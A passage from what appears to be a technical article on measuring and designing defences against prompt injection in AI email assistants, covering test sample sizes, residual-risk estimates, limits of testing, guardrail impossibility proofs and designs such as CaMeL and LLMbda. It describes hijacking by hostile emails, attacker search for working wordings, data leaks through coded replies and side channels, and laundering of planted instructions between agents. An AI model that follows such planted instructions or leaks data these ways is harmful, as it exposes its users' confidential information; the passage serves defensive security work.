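Sampling several answers to each prompt also creates families. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but gave the number of prompts that failed, not the number of responses. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses failed. A reader can estimate the share of such prompts that fail, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not how often a user would see a harmful response.

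### How much evidence is enough

The buyer can set the threshold $\tau$ by comparing the costs of the two mistakes he might make. He might rely on an insecure assistant, at a cost $C_{\text{leak}}$, or turn down a secure one, at a cost $C_{\text{reject}}$. Relying on it makes sense if

$$P(\text{insecure})\times C_{\text{leak}} \leq P(\text{secure})\times C_{\text{reject}}$$

using the probabilities after the test. If $O_0$ is the odds before the test that the assistant is insecure, the likelihood ratio has to be no higher than

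$$\tau=\frac{C_{\text{reject}}}{C_{\text{leak}}\times O_0}$$

Suppose a leak would cost the company $200,000, doing without a good assistant would cost $10,000, and 40 of the 100 assistants on the market are insecure. The odds before the test are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and $\tau$ is 0.075. If an insecure assistant fails on 1% of emails and a secure one on 0.5%, a tester needs 515 clean emails. One failed campaign of the 90-and-10 kind gives a ratio of 0.11, which is still slightly above $\tau$, and two give 0.012, which is well below it.

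The cost figures will be guesses, but an error in them matters far less than an error in the failure rate. If a leak would cost twice as much as assumed, $\tau$ halves and the tester needs another 138 emails. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds. The regulator needs 915 clean trials if the relevant rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

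### Where Kaur's calculation stops applying

Kaur assumes the failure rates, using published estimates as a guide, and says that such estimates are scarce. A buyer with a precise claim can decide how long a test should be without first knowing the true failure rate, which the test is meant to find. The claim states the highest rate he will tolerate, so he can work out how long a test must be to detect any higher rate. A developer who announces a clean result without a claim has no such rate to start from.

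The assumption that a secure system fails half as often as an insecure one affects Kaur's sample sizes much less than the crossing point. If a secure system almost never fails, the number of trials needed for a tenfold shift at 1% drops from 458 to 230, and no choice of secure rate can reduce it further. With 520 trials, the crossing point rises from 0.133% to about 0.25% if the secure rate is a tenth of the insecure one, and to about 0.45% if it is a hundredth. A single failure is stronger evidence of insecurity when secure systems are assumed to fail less often, so the surprising strength of clean results comes partly from comparing two systems that both fail fairly often.

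The most serious limit is that an attacker chooses his emails instead of drawing them at random from the tester's list. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 differently worded emails works, and works every time. A test of 520 random wordings has a 95% chance of including none that work. But an attacker with his own copy of the assistant can have a program try one wording a second. In eight hours it tries 28,800 and has a 94% chance of finding at least one that works, which he then sends to the company. His success rate is close to 100%, although the test result was correct. The difference between Reflection's static and adaptive results shows how far an attacker's success rate can exceed the rate measured in a test.

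Kaur acknowledges that a clean result on one set of inputs doesn't limit failures on another set, unless something links the two. To measure how different two such sets can be, Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar list, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from users. On one measure of shared wording, the listed prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real questions. Those users were mostly not attackers, though, so the comparison can't show whether the lists resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this. The version of the calculation that uses whole campaigns is less affected by this problem, because the tester's campaign can include the same search that an attacker would run.

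Searching can also reveal failures that random sampling misses. Nazeri and colleagues sampled a model's answers to one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and got no harmful ones, so the sample was compatible with a true rate of zero. They propose a method that uses the model's internal computations to steer towards harmful answers and adds up the exact probabilities of those it finds. Since the true rate can't be lower than this sum, the method can prove that a model sometimes gives harmful answers even when sampling found none. It covers one prompt at a time and needs access to the model's internals. If it finds nothing, the true rate could still be above zero.

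Instead of counting failures, testers can also measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if it didn't produce one, and extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this to predict failures among far more queries than anyone could test. The forecast depends on later queries resembling the test queries, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary users but a doubtful one for an attacker looking for something new.

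### Estimating the attack types that nobody has found

Software testers have a way to estimate how much they have missed, which they borrowed from ecology. A biologist who has caught 1,000 insects, and has seen many of the species only once, should expect the next catch to include new species. If he has seen every species dozens of times, he has probably found nearly all the common ones. The Good-Turing estimate makes this exact:

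$$P(\text{next observation is of a new type})\approx\frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of observations}}$$

The reasoning is that any of the observations could equally well have come last. An observation whose type appears only once in the sample would have been new if it had come last, so the share of such observations is a good guess at the chance that the next observation will be of a new type.

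Suppose 20 of 400 hostile emails succeed, using nine types of attack. Four types appear once, two appear twice, and three appear more often. The next email has about a 4 in 400 chance, or 1%, of succeeding in a way that the tester hasn't seen. If the vendor fixes all nine known weaknesses, the attack success rate should fall from 5% to about 1%. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of undiscovered types from the numbers seen once and twice. Here it gives $4^2/(2\times 2)=4$.

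When no attack succeeds, there are no types of successful attack to count and the formula gives a useless zero, so the tester has to count something that does occur. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program bombards software with random inputs to make it crash, by counting the paths that the inputs took through the code. In one test of an image-processing library, 63.6 million inputs caused no crash in 12 hours, but 447 paths had appeared only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 in 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared only once, and the chance was down to 8 in ten million. An undiscovered crash would have to be on a new path, so the chance that the next input would cause one can't be higher than the chance that it would take a new path. *Assurances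 in Software Testing* (2018) also recommends the estimate as an upper bound on the risk after a test without errors.

For the email assistant, the tester could count kinds of suspicious behaviour that stop short of a leak, such as opening a contract nobody asked for or drafting a reply to the stranger. If new kinds keep appearing, a leak may still appear too. But the tester would have to be confident that any leak would count as a new kind of behaviour, which is much easier to ensure when counting paths through code.

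The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts attacks into types. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, collected 6,366 mentions of attacks from research papers and reduced them to 2,521 distinct groups, and they found one attack with 29 names. If the tester in the example treated all 20 successful emails as different types, the estimate would rise from 1% to 5%. If he sorted them into three broad families, each with several emails, it would fall to zero. He should write down his definition of a type before the test, along with the scoring rule.

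What the formula measures also depends on who chooses the inputs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply it to problems that users encounter while trying new software, so the result is a share of users. In fuzzing, it is a share of the machine's random inputs. For hostile emails, it is a share of the tester's emails, and a criminal may write quite different ones. Their upper bound holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk in 53% of samples.

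*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates put the risk far too low for a fuzzer that learns from its earlier inputs, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns. Böhme's 2018 paper had found that the estimate worked reasonably well even for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusted the standard estimates might have to run the test orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of risk he thought he had. The estimates should also be too low for an attacker who gets better at fooling the assistant as he goes along.

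The estimate can also be too high, because a single input may reach many new pieces of code together and the formula counts each one as a separate discovery. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which one run visits 23 pieces of code and the formula produces a "probability" of 23. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain something seen only once, and on real software their method's median error was a fifth of the standard method's. A tester whose campaigns each find several related weaknesses should likewise count the campaigns that contain a weakness seen only once.

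Neither correction extends the estimate beyond the inputs the testing method can produce. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for what the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. Similarly, an estimate based on a program that writes hostile emails only in English does not cover emails in other languages.

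## Why testing cannot prove that no vulnerability exists

No matter how many hostile emails the assistant resists in a test, the next one might make it leak a contract. There are three separate reasons for this, which people often confuse: nobody can try every possible email, very rare failures take too long to observe, and attackers look for the emails that testers missed. Each needs a different remedy. Faster testing, for example, helps find rare failures but doesn't help against an attacker who writes in a way the tester never thought of.

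### Too many inputs to try

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), Edsger Dijkstra asked how anyone could know that a circuit in his university's computer multiplied correctly. The circuit took two 27-bit numbers, so there were $2^{54}$ possible multiplications, or about 18 million billion. Each took only tens of microseconds, but trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Although the circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. A sample of tests could miss a whole class of multiplications that the circuit got wrong. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

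The email assistant has far more possible inputs. If its model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible 100-token emails. Even testing each one once wouldn't prove that the assistant is secure, because a non-deterministic system can ignore the malicious instructions in an email nine times and follow them the tenth.

Dijkstra was writing about testing a "black box", without looking inside it. In *Structured programming*, he argued instead that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. This approach works for some of the assistant's ordinary code, but not yet for its model.

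### Security claims that no observation can refute

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) starts from the premise that a single break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a break-in may still happen. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, since a thief might guess his tomorrow.

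It follows that nobody can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary. Suppose a consultant tells the buyer that any assistant without a mail filter is insecure. To prove the consultant wrong, the buyer would have to find a secure assistant that has no filter, but the buyer can never observe that an assistant is secure. A claim that the filter is sufficient can be refuted by one successful attack on an assistant that has it.

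New attacks can therefore always justify adding a security measure, but no observation can justify dropping one. Useless measures accumulate, and nobody can rank the measures by importance. Herley's example is the advice to use a different random password for every account. Following it for 100 accounts, with moderately strong passwords, would be equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

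The weaker claim that a measure "improves" security has the same defect if nobody says what improvement to expect. If companies with and without a mail filter suffer leaks equally often, the filter's defenders can say that it is a second line of defence that hasn't been needed yet, that attackers are using an easier route for now, or that leaks are too rare for the comparison to detect a difference.

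Herley concludes that anyone who recommends a measure should state the conditions under which it makes an observable difference, so that a test can prove the claim wrong. The filter's vendor could claim that an attacker with eight hours and 200 emails succeeds less often when the filter is on. A tester can run the same campaigns with the filter on and off. If the test is large enough to detect a worthwhile difference and the tester finds none, the vendor should either find another reason for the filter or drop it.

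Herley's argument applies only to claims about an unlimited future, so some security claims can still be tested. The claim about the Contracts folder specifies an attacker, a budget and a tolerated rate, so a test can refute it, and a clean result can support it with 95% confidence. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. If an email in Hungarian makes the assistant leak a contract when English emails don't, the vendor can correct both the assistant and the claim, for example by limiting the claim to tested languages.

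### Rare failures take too long to observe

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers programs that control systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. If engineers ran ten copies of a system that exactly met this requirement, they would wait an average of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

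Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and choose each answer by a vote among the versions. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together is tiny. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would require the same testing that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

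A vendor can easily make the same mistake with an assistant that has two filters. If each filter misses 1 hostile email in 1,000, the vendor may multiply the rates and claim that only 1 in a million gets past both. But both filters may miss an email in an unusual language for the same reason, so the true rate could be close to 1 in 1,000. To find the true rate, the tester has to test the filters together.

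Testing time is less of an obstacle for an email assistant than for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that seldom receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 16 days, even at a failure rate of one in a billion. Someone testing an email assistant can also run many copies at once. With 100 copies and 30 seconds per email, they can send 3 million emails in about ten days, enough to bring the 95% limit down to 1 in a million.

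Campaigns by human experts are much slower. To support a claim that at most 1 attack in 1,000 succeeds, the tester needs 2,995 campaigns without a success. At eight hours each, that is about 12 years of full-time work for one person, and the vendor would probably replace the model several times before the tester finished.

### Attackers choose their inputs

Butler and Finelli assume that every input has the same small chance of causing a failure, and that inputs come from the system's environment, such as the weather around an aircraft. These assumptions don't account for an attacker who deliberately searches the software for bugs.

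As Kaur acknowledges, a test result then limits his success rate only if something links his emails to the tester's. One possible link is the assumption that, for every possible email, the attacker is at most $M$ times as likely to send it as the tester is. If $p_{\text{test}}$ is the chance that one of the tester's emails works and $p_{\text{attack}}$ the chance that one of the attacker's does, then

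$$p_{\text{attack}} \leq M \times p_{\text{test}}$$

After 520 clean emails, the 95% limit on $p_{\text{test}}$ is 0.57%. If $M$ is 10, the limit on $p_{\text{attack}}$ is 5.7%. But if the attacker always sends one particular email that the tester would write once in a million times, $M$ is at least a million, and the limit on $p_{\text{attack}}$ is far above 100%, so it rules out nothing.

Nobody knows $M$ for real attackers. Sending more emails from the same list or program lowers the limit on $p_{\text{test}}$ but leaves $M$ unchanged. To lower $M$, the tester has to write emails more like the attacker's, which is a reason to use adaptive attacks.

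### Vassilev's proof

These arguments leave open whether any given system has a weakness. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that every system has one. He adapts a famous result in logic to AI guardrails, by which he means all the policies, filters and monitoring that keep a system within its rules. The magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published the article in May 2026.

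In the proof, a policy $\Pi$ determines which prompts a system blocks, and $\Gamma$ is the set of those prompts. Vassilev treats guardrails as checkers. A checker $C$ is a program that takes a statement $T$ and a proposed proof $p$ and returns 1 only if $T$ is true and $p$ is valid.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Gregory Chaitin later gave a version of this result that uses the length of computer programs, and Vassilev applies it to blocked prompts:

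1. The set $\Gamma$ is infinite, because anyone can turn a blocked prompt into a longer one by adding a harmless sentence.
2. Choose a number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that prints the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many prompts in $\Gamma$.
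3. Write a program that goes through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first. If the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt $x$, the program prints $x$ and stops.
4. The only part of this program that depends on $n$ is the number itself, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. If $n$ is large enough, the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits.
5. If the program ever printed a prompt $x$, the statement about $x$ would be false, because a program shorter than $n$ bits had just printed it. But the checker accepts only true statements. The program therefore never prints anything, which means that the checker never accepts a proof, although the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

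So for some true statement $T$,

$$C(T,p)\neq 1 \quad\text{for every proof } p$$

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and hence that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the steps above. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that print $x$, not whether $x$ is harmful. The policy also already blocks the prompt $x$, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing how short a program could print it.

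Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle a filter could look up each one in a complete list. He notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to go through them all. That is true, but Dijkstra described the same obstacle for the multiplier, and it doesn't depend on Gödel.

### Two systems that no prompt can defeat

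Suppose a system refuses every prompt. The set $\Gamma$ then contains all prompts, and every numbered step of the proof still works, yet no prompt can get forbidden information out of the system. Vassilev's conclusion is false for this system, so the proof needs at least one more assumption, such as that the system must answer harmless questions.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) makes an assumption of this kind explicit. It gives a computer-checked proof about wrappers, which are software that can rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. No wrapper can rewrite similar prompts in similar ways, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe. The second requirement matters because a wrapper could make every output safe by replacing every prompt with the same safe one, but it would be useless. The basic theorem guarantees only that a prompt exactly on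 the line between safe and unsafe gets through. Showing that clearly unsafe prompts get through requires further assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover output filters, human review, changes to the model or systems that may reject a prompt.

Experiments with real defences show a similar conflict between security and usefulness. *PISmith* (2026) attacked several defences against prompt injection on a small model and found that the more resistant ones also blocked harmless material.

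The other system can perform only a short list of harmless actions. Suppose ordinary code lets the assistant answer strangers only with the sentence "We have received your email". An attacker who gains complete control of the model still can't make the assistant send him a contract. Unlike the system that refuses everything, this one is of some use, so Vassilev's conclusion doesn't hold even if we require a system to be a little useful.

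But the actions have to be harmless in every combination. If the assistant can read the contracts and choose among five standard replies, an attacker could get it to use the replies as a code. Nine replies can convey a six-digit price, since $5^9$ is almost two million.

Vassilev's conclusion may still be true of assistants that answer freely. Every model in Gray Swan's competition failed at least once, which is better evidence for the conclusion than the proof is.

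### What the rulebook theorem rules out

Another theorem concerns the programs an AI agent writes, rather than the prompts it receives. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a hypothetical gatekeeper who decides from the code whether each program may run. The gatekeeper has one finite rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

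One rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the safe opens. But no rulebook can certify every program that obeys this rule without also certifying one that breaks it. This follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which showed that no procedure can confirm, for every computation that runs forever, that it will never stop. Consider a program that works on a puzzle and opens the safe if it finds a solution. To certify it, the gatekeeper would have to prove that the puzzle has no solution. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. It obeys the rule only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote the paper.

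His other two rules are that a program's published output must not depend on a secret and that the program must eventually answer every request. For each rule, no rulebook can identify exactly the programs that comply or exactly those that don't.

For the forbidden action, the theorem rules out a rulebook that approves every safe program, approves no unsafe one and has checkable evidence for each approval. It assumes that the agent can write any program and that programs can run without a time limit. The theorem still allows a gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program, but such a gatekeeper will fail to approve some harmless ones, which makes the system less useful without breaching its security. A gatekeeper that refuses everything is consistent with this theorem but contradicts Vassilev's conclusion that harmful prompts always get through.

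Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper can meet every requirement if there is a checkable list that includes every program he must allow and none that he must refuse. For example, he could allow only programs that return a fixed number. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for extending the core of an operating system, similarly admits only programs it can prove safe. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can decide every case, but judging some programs takes him about as long as running them.

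The difficulty rarely arises by accident. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching a program for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but watching for 128 steps missed none. He then wrote programs that ran a particular gatekeeper on themselves and did the opposite of its verdict. These programs defeated every gatekeeper that took less than the full time limit to decide.

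A buyer of a programming agent should therefore expect a strict gatekeeper to reject some harmless code. The theorem matters less for an email assistant that can only call a few fixed functions.

### What an attack costs to find

Proving that an attack exists doesn't show how hard it is to find. Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for constructing a prompt. Even a good cipher can be broken by trying every key, but with a 128-bit key and a trillion guesses a second, this would take about ten billion billion years. Security has always meant making attacks impractical. Herley likewise criticises a textbook principle that attackers will use any means they can, and argues that it is more useful to assume realistic limits on their knowledge and resources.

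However, the evidence that a language model is secure is weaker than the evidence for a cipher. Anyone can calculate how much computation it would take to try every key, and cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts. For a language model, testers can only measure how much effort earlier attacks took, which was hours in recent expert tests, and a new tool can make the next attack much easier.

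The cost of finding an attack also has to exceed what the attacker can earn from all his victims together. Suppose a thief spends $10,000 to find an email that works, and each stolen contract is worth $300. He would lose money by attacking one company, but if 1,000 companies use the same assistant and the email works on all of them, he makes $290,000. If the vendor repairs the weakness after 20 thefts, he has earned only $6,000 and loses $4,000 overall. A quick repair can therefore make an attack unprofitable without making it harder to find.

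In June 2026, NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* recommended that organisations have red teams constantly search for new attacks, keep updating guardrails against the attacks they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Vassilev concedes that this may be expensive for defenders too. The advice is sound even if his proof is flawed, because attackers keep finding new attacks.

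Constantly fixing vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily make attacks harder to find. If 1 wording in 10,000 works and each update blocks only the reported wording, an attacker needs about as many tries as before to find another. An update has to block a whole family of attacks to make the search harder. Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do helps even if hijacking it never gets harder.

### Evidence that the cost is rising

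The numbers of attacks a vendor has blocked and weaknesses it has repaired are hard to interpret, because both also go up when weaknesses become easier to find. A more informative measure is how much time and money attackers spend before their first success, when each new release faces the same kind of campaign, with equally skilled attackers and the same goal and scoring rule. Failed campaigns have to count too. If three campaigns in ten succeed after about two hours and the other seven have not succeeded by the eight-hour limit, the median time to success is more than eight hours, whereas counting only the successful campaigns would give about two.

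The testers should also attack the old release again with the latest tools. Suppose the median time to break the assistant was six hours for release 4.2 in March and is five hours for release 5.0 in September. If the September testers need only two hours to break release 4.2, the attackers' tools have improved, and the new release is much harder to break than the old one. Without this retest, the vendor would seem to have made the assistant weaker. The buyer is still slightly worse off than in March, because breaking the current release takes five hours instead of six.

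After each repair, testers can record how long the next successful attack takes and whether it is a variation on the one the vendor just blocked. If variations keep working within minutes, the repairs are too narrow. If a vendor has to keep raising the reward it offers outsiders before anyone reports a working attack, attacks are probably getting harder to find, although researchers may instead have lost interest or found a buyer who pays more.

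Herley's advice applies to the guardrails, which will otherwise accumulate with every update. The testers can switch off one guardrail at a time and repeat the campaigns. If attacks are no easier without it, the vendor can consider removing it. The vendor should then retest the others before removing a second, because two guardrails that stop the same attacks will each look useless while the other is on.

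## Security that comes from the design around the model

If the email assistant's account on the mail server has no right to send mail, no email can make the assistant send a contract to a stranger. This holds for every possible email, including those in languages that nobody tested, because the server rejects the request regardless of what the model writes. Ordinary software like this is deterministic (it treats the same input the same way every time), so an inspector can confirm the restriction by reading one line of configuration and trying to send one message. Testing the model with a million hostile emails could not provide the same assurance about the model itself.

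Documents are also stronger evidence for the design around the model than for the model itself. A dated copy of the server's settings can support the claim that the assistant can't send mail, and hardware attestation can show that the inspected software is the software now running. But the claim rules out only one harmful outcome and doesn't establish how often a stranger can hijack the model.

### Three permissions that together allow theft

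The assistant has three kinds of permission:

- It reads incoming mail and attachments from anyone.
- It reads the employee's older mail and searches the company's files.
- It sends messages and attachments to any address.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who wants to steal data by email needs all three, so a company can block the theft by removing any one of them.

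| What the company removes | Why the theft fails | What the assistant can no longer do | What could bring the danger back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text: it reads only mail from colleagues | The stranger's instructions don't reach the model | Answer suppliers and customers | A colleague forwards a stranger's email, or a file contains text from outside |
| Private data: it sees only the message it is answering | The model has nothing to steal | Look up an invoice or an earlier promise | The message quotes something confidential, or the assistant remembers earlier sessions |
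| Sending: it writes drafts, and an employee sends them | The model can't reach the stranger | Answer mail overnight | Another way out, such as a calendar invitation or a web request, or an employee who sends drafts unread |

For most companies, the third removal probably limits the assistant least, because it can still search and write. A milder version lets it send mail only to approved addresses. That stops a stranger, but not a dishonest supplier on the list or a thief who has broken into a supplier's account.

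The company can also remove a capability temporarily. In Kenneth Biba's 1977 security model, a program that reads untrustworthy data drops to a lower level of trust and can no longer authorise important actions. Under this rule, the assistant loses the right to send as soon as it opens a stranger's email, and regains it only in a new session with an empty memory.

None of these limits ensures that the assistant's answers are true. A hijacked assistant that can't send anything can still put a false bank account number in a summary, and the employee who reads it may send money to the attacker.

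### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Many buyers want an assistant with all three permissions. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps all three and controls how data moves between them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that it ended two and a half years of very little progress. CaMeL builds on his 2023 proposal to split an assistant into two models, only one of which reads untrusted text.

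*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to answer the latest email from Brown Ltd, a supplier, and attach the invoice the supplier asks about.

1. A "privileged" model reads the employee's request and writes a plan as a short program: get Brown's latest email, find the invoice number in it, fetch that invoice, and send it to Brown's address. This model never sees the email.
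2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line.
3. To get the invoice number, the interpreter passes the email to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that looks at the action, the values it uses and their tags, and then allows or denies it.

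Hidden instructions in Brown's email can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never read them. They can still change a value. If the quarantined model returns the name of a contract instead of an invoice number, the plan will fetch the contract and try to send it to Brown. Here the tags matter. The contract's tag allows only employees to read it, so the policy denies the action. A value that the interpreter computes from two others carries the restrictions of both:

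$$\text{Readers}(x \text{ combined with } y)=\text{Readers}(x)\cap\text{Readers}(y)$$

If the assistant writes a reply using both the contract and Brown's email, only people who may read both can receive it.

Splitting the assistant into two models does not by itself make it secure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows this with computer-checked definitions of such designs. In one example, the plan has the quarantined model write a reply from an employee's private notes and an attacker's email. Without tags, the model can copy the notes into the reply, which the plan then sends to the attacker. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) had already noted that when a quarantined model drafts a reply for an email assistant, the reply can contain sensitive data or new hostile instructions for the employee's colleagues.

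Because the plan is a program, software can also check it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' addition to CaMeL turns the plan into a diagram of all the states it could pass through and searches them for violations of rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send message}\Rightarrow\text{recipient trusted})$$

Here **AG** means "in every state on every path". If the rule fails, the checker returns a path that breaks it, and the privileged model uses that path to repair the plan. The diagram allows a loop to repeat any number of times, including numbers that can't occur, so the checker will reject some safe plans.

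### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of them, compared with 84% for the same model without a defence, and none of the attacks it was built to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended model. These figures come from CaMeL's developers and are quoted in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, who work for a security vendor.

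Other researchers have measured a larger drop in task completion. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with automated adaptive attacks. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash did tasks in a workplace chat program, the attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time without a defence and never with CaMeL. CaMeL also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 81% to 24% when there was no attack.

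Much of the loss in task completion can come from the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with the policy checks off and 18 with them on. A buyer should therefore check that a vendor measured its completion rate and its attack success rate with the same policies switched on.

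CaMeL does worst on tasks that can't be planned in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks in which the agent has to react to what it finds, such as a website that emails it a login code. With CaMeL, none of the four main models completed any of them, whereas GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded either, but a system that refuses every request would get the same score. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, which helps explain CaMeL's better results there. For the email assistant, CaMeL suits a specific request like "send Brown the invoice it asks about" but not an open-ended one like "do whatever Brown needs".

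CaMeL may reduce task completion less as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### What CaMeL lets through

CaMeL's developers excluded attacks that affect only text, for example by making a summary misleading. They also showed that information can leak through side channels, which are indirect signs such as whether a program stopped with an error.

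Garby and colleagues found two further leaks. In the first, CaMeL tags a value as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not when the program skips that step, even though the unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. The second is in the software around the interpreter, which restarts a plan after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. A one-bit leak is rarely serious, but repeated attempts can reveal a whole secret. A six-digit price has a million possible values, so 20 bits are enough to identify it ($2^{20}\approx 1.05$ million).

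Their alternative, LLMbda, is the strongest successor to CaMeL so far in what it proves. It is a small programming language in which every value has a label such as "secret" or "untrusted", and every step of a program passes the labels on. They proved that for any two secrets $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$P(\text{what an outsider sees}\mid s_1)=P(\text{what an outsider sees}\mid s_2)$$

apart from differences in whether the program finishes. In other words, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the outsider learns nothing about the secret from the output. A second theorem covers programs that deliberately relax one kind of label, and it holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted text. A computer checked the proofs in the language Lean, and the program that calls the model is the same one that the theorems describe. The proofs make no assumption that the model resists attack.

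An agent written in this language completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In about two-thirds of the task and attack pairings, the attack was easy to resist because it needed an action that would never appear in the plan. The test was also small and covered only banking, so it is weak evidence of how many office tasks such an agent could complete.

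Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file that the attacker had replaced with his own payment request. To do such tasks, the plan has to "endorse" the file, which means treating untrusted content as trusted. When the researchers removed this option, the attack failed, but on the two models they tested this way, the agent completed five or six fewer of the 48 runs. No label can distinguish a real bill from a forged one, so the company would need another check, such as comparing the account number with one it already holds for that supplier.

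A guarantee for one agent also may not cover a system of several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and a planted instruction still made it send private data out. One agent had included untrusted text in a request to another, which treated the whole request as trusted. The researchers then made the agents send instructions and data through separate channels. In tests with five models and 949 attacks on each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with separate channels. The attacks were fixed and never worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the reasoning behind the design is better evidence of security than the 0.0% result.

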